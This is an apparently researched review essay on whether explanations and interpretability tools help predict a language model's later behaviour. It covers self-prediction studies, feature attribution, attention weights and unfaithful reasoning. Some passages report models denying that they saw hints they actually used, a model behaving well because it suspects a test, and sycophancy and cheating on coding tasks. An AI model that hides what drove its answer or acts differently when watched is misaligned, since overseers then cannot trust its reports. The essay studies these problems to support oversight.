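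Karvonen and colleagues got better transfer by training models to make predictions instead of writing explanations. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer Yes or No to about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour. None of these claims came from the hint tests, but the model became better at judging whether a user's opinion had changed its verdict on a moral dilemma. Before training, it always answered Yes. Afterwards, it answered Yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9 per cent of those where it had not. Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations, answered Yes in 67 and 12 per cent of these cases respectively. On new claims from real conversations, however, the trained models only roughly matched Opus 4.8, which had no special training.

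### Does a model know more about itself than a trained outsider?

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have learned its habits from examples, as any outsider could, or it may have self-knowledge that outsiders lack, often called privileged access. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced a cross-training test in *Looking Inward* to distinguish these explanations. They train the target model and a second model on the same examples of the target's behaviour, then compare how well the two predict it in new cases.

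Llama 70B correctly predicted simple properties of its own answers, such as the second character, 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted them 31.8 per cent of the time. Llama had no such advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer when the user questioned it, scoring 74.5 per cent to GPT-4o's 76.5 per cent.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 23,944 training claims about each. With either model as the target, the outsider predicted it about as well as the target predicted itself. This is puzzling because Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that a Qwen3-8B target had a large advantage over a Llama-3.1-8B outsider. The models predicted how removing a hint would affect Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen was exactly right 83.4 per cent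 of the time and Llama 58.1 per cent.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that because the behaviour is so varied, both models may still be learning the target's general habits, so any inside information has not yet made a difference. Another possibility is that Qwen could work out its answer without the hint by solving the multiple-choice question, whereas it can't as easily work out what it would write in several hundred tokens after an edit. Binder and colleagues similarly found that models struggled to predict properties of their longer answers. But this possibility doesn't explain why Llama 70B had no advantage in predicting its own changes of mind.

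The strongest recent evidence for privileged access comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026). It added a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about the model's behaviour. On tests for misbehaviour such as sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, the observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.796 for activation oracles. Two other models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. These gaps probably overstate the advantage of self-knowledge, because a more capable outside model without this training scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts. The tests are also about what the model has already done, whereas CHIVE's claims are about what it would do after an edit.

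Cross-training can also give a different result from Mayne and colleagues' comparison, in which a model's own explanations were slightly more helpful than those of other models. Suppose a hiring model marks down anyone who arrives late. When it rejects Priya, its explanation mentions her lateness, while another model that also rejects her mentions her history degree. The hiring model's explanation better predicts its next decision. But if the other model trains on 20,000 of the hiring model's decisions, it can learn the lateness rule too, and the hiring model's advantage disappears. Both results are therefore consistent with a model that has information only about its general habits.

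The cross-training test may also have been too small to detect such an advantage, which was only about one percentage point of accuracy in Mayne and colleagues' study. With 1,497 test claims and an accuracy of around 75 per cent, the standard error of a single model's accuracy is already about 1.1 points.

### What the null result leaves open

The tools in the CHIVE test could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change the prompt or the activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor has to guess. As a result, nobody knows the highest score a read-only tool could reach. An AUROC of 0.81 leaves room for improvement, but some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

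The filters also favoured behaviour with clear causes. Dropping them increased the number of claims about Gemma to 4,433, and the tools still didn't help. However, all of these claims are about effects that an edit to the prompt can reveal, and companies most need such tools when they can't run the edit. In a comment on the forum version, co-author Samuel Marks gives the example of a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, but doesn't say so. Checking this with edits would require a realistic scenario in which the model could do serious harm, which is hard to build. Marks considers the CHIVE test fair and its result evidence against the tools, but says it doesn't test the strongest case for them.

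Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In their August post, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence at most. They add that most case studies in system cards don't compare the results with those of a reader who sees only the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

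Some researchers value these tools mainly for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of. The CHIVE test does not measure this, since every claim already names a possible cause. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Four cases are too few to show that the tools rarely suggest anything new, but these examples are less impressive than they first appear.

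Karvonen and colleagues did not test attention weights or Integrated Gradients. Attention weights don't show how much a token changed the answer, so there is little reason to expect them to do better than the three tools. Integrated Gradients is more promising, because its scores are closer to what the autoencoder's descriptions left out. It might have given "max" and "min" high scores in the animation script. But using it requires first choosing a single number to explain, such as the probability of the "9" in Gemma's wrong answer. The scores also wouldn't show that "upper" and "lower" would still mislead Gemma more than half the time. And because Integrated Gradients runs the model on altered inputs, it might not qualify as a read-only tool.

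## Why a correct explanation of one answer may not predict the next

Even if a high Integrated Gradients score for "max" in the animation script is correct, a reader may still not know what Gemma would write if the parameter were called "upper". Any explanation of a single answer, even an entirely true one, may not be enough to predict the model's answer to a changed input.

### What an explanation has to add

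An explanation can improve the best possible prediction only if it contains something about the new answer that the predictor can't get from the inputs and answers it has already seen, or from its own knowledge. Information theory expresses this as conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y'; E \mid X, Y, X', K) = H(Y' \mid X, Y, X', K) - H(Y' \mid X, Y, X', K, E).$$

Y′ is the target model's answer to the new input X′, E is the explanation, X and Y are the inputs and answers already shown, and K is whatever else the predictor knows. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit when Yes and No are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The formula gives how much, on average, adding the explanation reduces the predictor's uncertainty about the new answer. Hong and Roth make the same comparison in practice with their two guesses.

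Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed a similar measure of how much information an explanation adds about a prediction, given what the user already understands. The best explanation therefore differs between users. But their measure concerns the answer being explained, which the predictor in an altered-input test already has, so the formula above uses the next answer instead.

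An explanation can reduce a predictor's uncertainty without making its guesses more accurate. Suppose a predictor gives Yes a 90 per cent chance, and reading the explanation changes this to 80 or 100 per cent, equally often. The explanation provides about 0.11 bits of information on average, but the predictor guesses Yes either way and is still right 90 per cent of the time. This improvement can show up in a test that scores probabilities, like ALMANACS, but not in one that counts correct guesses.

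Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed only from an input and its output adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can still help someone who doesn't know the target model, because computing them requires access to that model. The proof applies more directly to the replacement explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study, which came from other models and still produced most of the gain. These explanations may have helped the predictors think about the case, or shown them how language models generally judge such cases.

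Real predictors fall short of ideal readers. Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation can help people extract information they already had. It can also distract them, whereas an ideal reader would ignore anything useless.

### Two hiring rules with the same scores

Suppose a hiring model considers only whether an applicant has a degree (x₁) and experience (x₂), where 1 means yes and 0 means no. One possible rule, AND, accepts only applicants with both. Another, OR, accepts anyone with at least one:

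$$f_{\text{AND}} = x_1x_2, \qquad f_{\text{OR}} = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2.$$

Jason has both, so his input is (1, 1) and both rules accept him. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from the reference input (0, 0) to (1, 1). Under AND, the gradient for the degree is x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path and averages 0.5. Under OR, it is 1 − x₂, which falls from 1 to 0 and also averages 0.5. The average gradient for experience is also 0.5 under both rules.

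| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output for Jason, (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients scores for Jason | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Output for an applicant with only a degree, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The scores are correct for both rules and add up to the full difference in output between Jason and the reference input. But a predictor who considers AND and OR equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty about the model's answer for the applicant with only a degree, both before and after seeing the scores.

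Many more rules share these scores. For any number c between 0 and 1, the function

$$f_c = c(x_1 + x_2) + (1 - 2c)x_1x_2$$

gives 0 on the reference input, 1 for Jason and scores of (0.5, 0.5). Its output for the applicant with only a degree is c, so the scores are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. They do exclude some possibilities. A model that looked only at the degree would have scores of (1, 0), so a predictor who had suspected this would learn something.

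### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result for attribution methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change from the reference output (or from the average reference output, if there are several reference inputs). The second, which they call linearity, means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which usually uses the training data as its reference.

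Two hypothetical models can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Each gives an applicant with no experience a 0.3 probability of Yes and one with ten years of experience a probability of 0.8. In the first model, the probability is still rising at ten years, while in the second it peaked at eight and is falling. If nothing else about the applicant matters, then by completeness the score for experience must be 0.5 in both models. Although that score is positive, an eleventh year would raise the probability of Yes in the first model and lower it in the second.

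The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within some range around its actual value, and at least some of the reference data must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, for any specified behaviour near the input, the possible models must include one that behaves that way there and follows a simple, piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy this. Under these assumptions, any score for a feature is compatible with any behaviour near the input.

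Now suppose a user must decide from the scores which of two behaviours the model has, such as rising or falling. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second, each measured on the possible model where the user does worst. For every way of using the scores, the theorem gives

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

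Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and so already reaches this limit.

This worst-case result means that completeness and linearity can't guarantee useful predictions, though a reader of a heat map may still do better than guessing. A predictor may know that the networks people train rarely behave like the constructed counterexamples, and that knowledge belongs in K. So the theorem is compatible with the experiment in which Integrated Gradients helped people predict how a model would classify leaves.

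Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because they describe how the model behaves near the input, which both questions were about. On images, every method was close to random guessing. This result matters less for heat maps, because the researchers asked about single pixels and people look at whole regions.

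The exceptions are linear models, whose behaviour the attribution methods identify correctly, and sufficiently small changes, for which the plain gradient is enough. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would give an over 90 per cent chance of detecting a model's dependence on a group of ten features, with no false alarms, provided that its output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

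A different reference input can sometimes distinguish the two rules too. If (1, 0) replaces (0, 0) as the reference, Jason's scores become (0, 1) under AND and (0, 0) under OR. But this works only because the sum of the scores now depends on the model's output for (1, 0), which is the answer the predictor was supposed to predict.

### One counterfactual and 64 remaining rules

A counterfactual explanation separates AND from OR without a special reference input. Under AND, removing Jason's degree is enough to change the Yes to a No. Under OR, both the degree and the experience must be removed. If the search has tried every smaller change, the explanation under OR also shows that an applicant with only a degree would get a Yes, because removing the experience alone can't have changed the answer.

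Suppose there is a third feature, such as a good interview, and Jason has all three, so his input is (1, 1, 1). The explanation is that (0, 1, 1), the same applicant without the degree, would get a No. This is true whether the model requires only the degree or all three features. But the first rule accepts (1, 0, 1), an applicant with a degree and a good interview but no experience, and the second rejects them.

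Three yes/no features allow 256 rules. Knowing the answers for (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) leaves 64, and exactly half of these accept the applicant (1, 0, 1). So a predictor who considered every rule equally likely would have learned nothing about that applicant. People and language models learn something from counterfactuals because they expect simple rules, so the explanation helps them only to the extent that the model's rule matches that expectation.

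In this case, Integrated Gradients can distinguish the two rules, which the counterfactual does not. Its scores are (1, 0, 0) if the degree alone decides the answer and one third each if the model requires all three features. Listing every single-feature change that flips the answer would also distinguish the rules, but would require running the model once for each feature.

Guo and colleagues used a medical example based on chest X-rays to compare how much information different explanations carry on their own. Examples of similar patients, including the nearest one for whom the model made a different prediction, carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP did. This supports counterfactuals only indirectly, because knowing whether a patient is ill is different from knowing what the model will predict next.

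### The debate over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned the practice of treating attention weights as the reasons for an answer. They focused mainly on the BiLSTM with a single attention mechanism. They first compared how attention weights and gradients ranked the words in a text. On film reviews, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately.

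They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one experiment, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found almost completely different ones. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model gave the review a score of 0.01 in both cases.

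One exception was that changing the attention weights usually did change the model's output when it concluded from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. This may be because a few words in such notes are decisive. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients are not the ground truth and that one answer may have several plausible explanations.

In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter develop this last point, arguing that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists. They also object that Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, so no actual model had been shown to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to give the same outputs as the original with different attention. They succeeded, but their weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found.

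They also tested whether the weights helped a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect classification.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
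| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the original weights than with equal weights on all four tasks, and better than with the deliberately different weights on three, so the original weights contained useful information about the texts. But the simpler model was predicting the correct labels rather than the original model's answers. It also received the weights at test time, so the weights could have leaked the label. Attention also helped in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments with student models, which avoided both problems and are therefore better evidence that attention helps predict a model's answers.

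Neither side of the debate tested whether attention helps people predict a model's next answer. Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights can produce the same answer, but attention could still help with prediction if the weights that real models produce correlate with their later answers. A bigger problem for prediction is that the model computes new weights for every input. A weight of 0.67 on "degree" in Jason's application doesn't determine the word's weight in Priya's, or which word would replace it if Jason had no degree.

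*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate over attention as explanation mostly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers, whereas a transformer has many attention heads across many layers. Reading attention directly seems even less reliable in transformers. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the most attention in 98 per cent of the heads of LLaMA and similar models, although it carries little meaning.

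Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, removed tokens from four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to see which measure best identified the important ones. Raw attention did worst of the four measures, even though they had excluded tokens like the first one from the comparison. Their best measure also includes what each token contributes to the result:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j).$$

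Here α is the attention weight, ṽ is the token's value vector after the layer's output transformation, and o is the output of the attention layer. A token with a large weight contributes little if its vector is short or nearly perpendicular to o. If the vector points in the opposite direction to o, the contribution is negative.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, ran an experiment closer to those of 2019. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, they increased attention to punctuation and to words such as "the" and "of" by 16 to 24 per cent, with no overall benefit. They also measured the effect on predictions at longer distances, but confirmed the increase in attention only for nearby tokens, so it is less certain that attention shifted at longer distances.

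The more faithful method also varies. In *ICE* (2026), gradients scored 73.4 per cent and attention 59.6 per cent for one model in French. For another model in German, attention scored slightly higher, at 82.7 per cent compared with 80.4 per cent for gradients.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show that attention can predict a model's behaviour if each attention head is given a learned weight. They deleted random parts of 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and learned the weights from how the probability of the model's original response changed. On new texts, the weighted attention predicted the effect of deletions about as well as methods that need many trial deletions for each text. A plain average over the heads did much worse, especially for Phi-3.5-Mini.

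This resembles an altered-input test in which the alterations are deletions. It is easier in one respect, because the method predicts only how likely the original response remains, not what the model would output instead. But it suggests that attention did poorly in ALMANACS partly because the explanations listed the top tokens from the final layer, and that GPT-4 might have learned more from a better combination of heads.

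### True reasons that leave something out

A rationalisation can fail more simply, by not mentioning what changed the answer. The early demonstration for modern language models was *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), adding text that suggested a particular answer significantly shifted models' outputs, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

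Later work found the same problem in newer models trained to reason at length, which sometimes denied having seen a hint while using it in their answer. One wrote, "I don't see any hints in this question". Mayne and colleagues point out that recent models rarely follow such hints, so the omission may matter less often than it used to. But explanations can also leave out ordinary features, such as race and marital status in one of Mayne and colleagues' income examples.

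*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues instead that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For prediction, the disagreement matters only when the hint changes. Suppose the prompt about Jason includes a remark that the manager likes him, and the model says Yes because of both the remark and his degree. An explanation that cites only the degree is true but incomplete. It could still help someone predict the model's answer if the degree were removed and the remark stayed, but it would mislead someone predicting the answer without the remark.

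Even an explanation that mentions every influence may not say how the model weighs them against each other. Suppose two hiring models say Yes when their total is above zero:

$$A = 3d + 0.1y - 2, \qquad B = 3d + 0.5y - 2,$$

where d is 1 for an applicant with a degree and 0 otherwise, and y is the number of years of experience. With a degree and two years, Jason has a total of 1.2 under A and 2 under B, so both models accept him. Both could truthfully explain that his degree mattered most and that his experience also helped. For an applicant with ten years of experience and no degree, A's total is −1 and B's is 3. To predict this, a reader would have to know that a degree is worth 30 years of experience to A but only 6 to B.

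People rarely say how much one feature counts against another when they explain their decisions, and models that learned to explain from human writing probably don't either. This may partly explain why explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study became less useful as more features changed. Knowing whether a feature helped or hurt is often enough to predict the effect of one change, but when several changes push the answer in opposite directions, the predictor also has to know how much each one matters.

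### Why general rules should carry over better

A predictor who is told "The model requires both a degree and experience" can work out the answer for an applicant with only a degree, which the scores of 0.5 and 0.5 don't make possible. Similarly, "A degree is worth six years of experience" is enough to predict the answer for the applicant with ten years and no degree. Both statements apply to inputs that nobody has tried, so they reduce the uncertainty about many new answers at once. A local score describes one input, and the predictor has to guess which others it applies to. Global descriptions, and reasons stated as general rules, should therefore be more useful for prediction than local scores.

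The evidence fits this expectation but doesn't test it directly. GPT-4 predicted the artificial linear model much better when it had the weights, but it also had local notes. The list of 40 cue words helped people change BERT's answers on new hotel reviews, but not predict them. In *ConSim*, the predictor got the global explanation before the examples and the local ones alongside them. The local explanations added nothing, and even the global one clearly helped only when the class names were hidden. The attention method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues also relies on something general, since it learns which heads matter once and applies the result to every new text.

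A rule that covers more cases can also be wrong about more of them, as happened with the principle GPT-5.2 gave for its choice in the driving dilemma. If the model had said only that four men would die if the car continued straight, its explanation would not have suggested any answer for the case with the men and women swapped.

Rules also have to be short enough to use. The true weights of the linear hotel review classifier completely described its behaviour on every input, but the list was far too long for people to apply.
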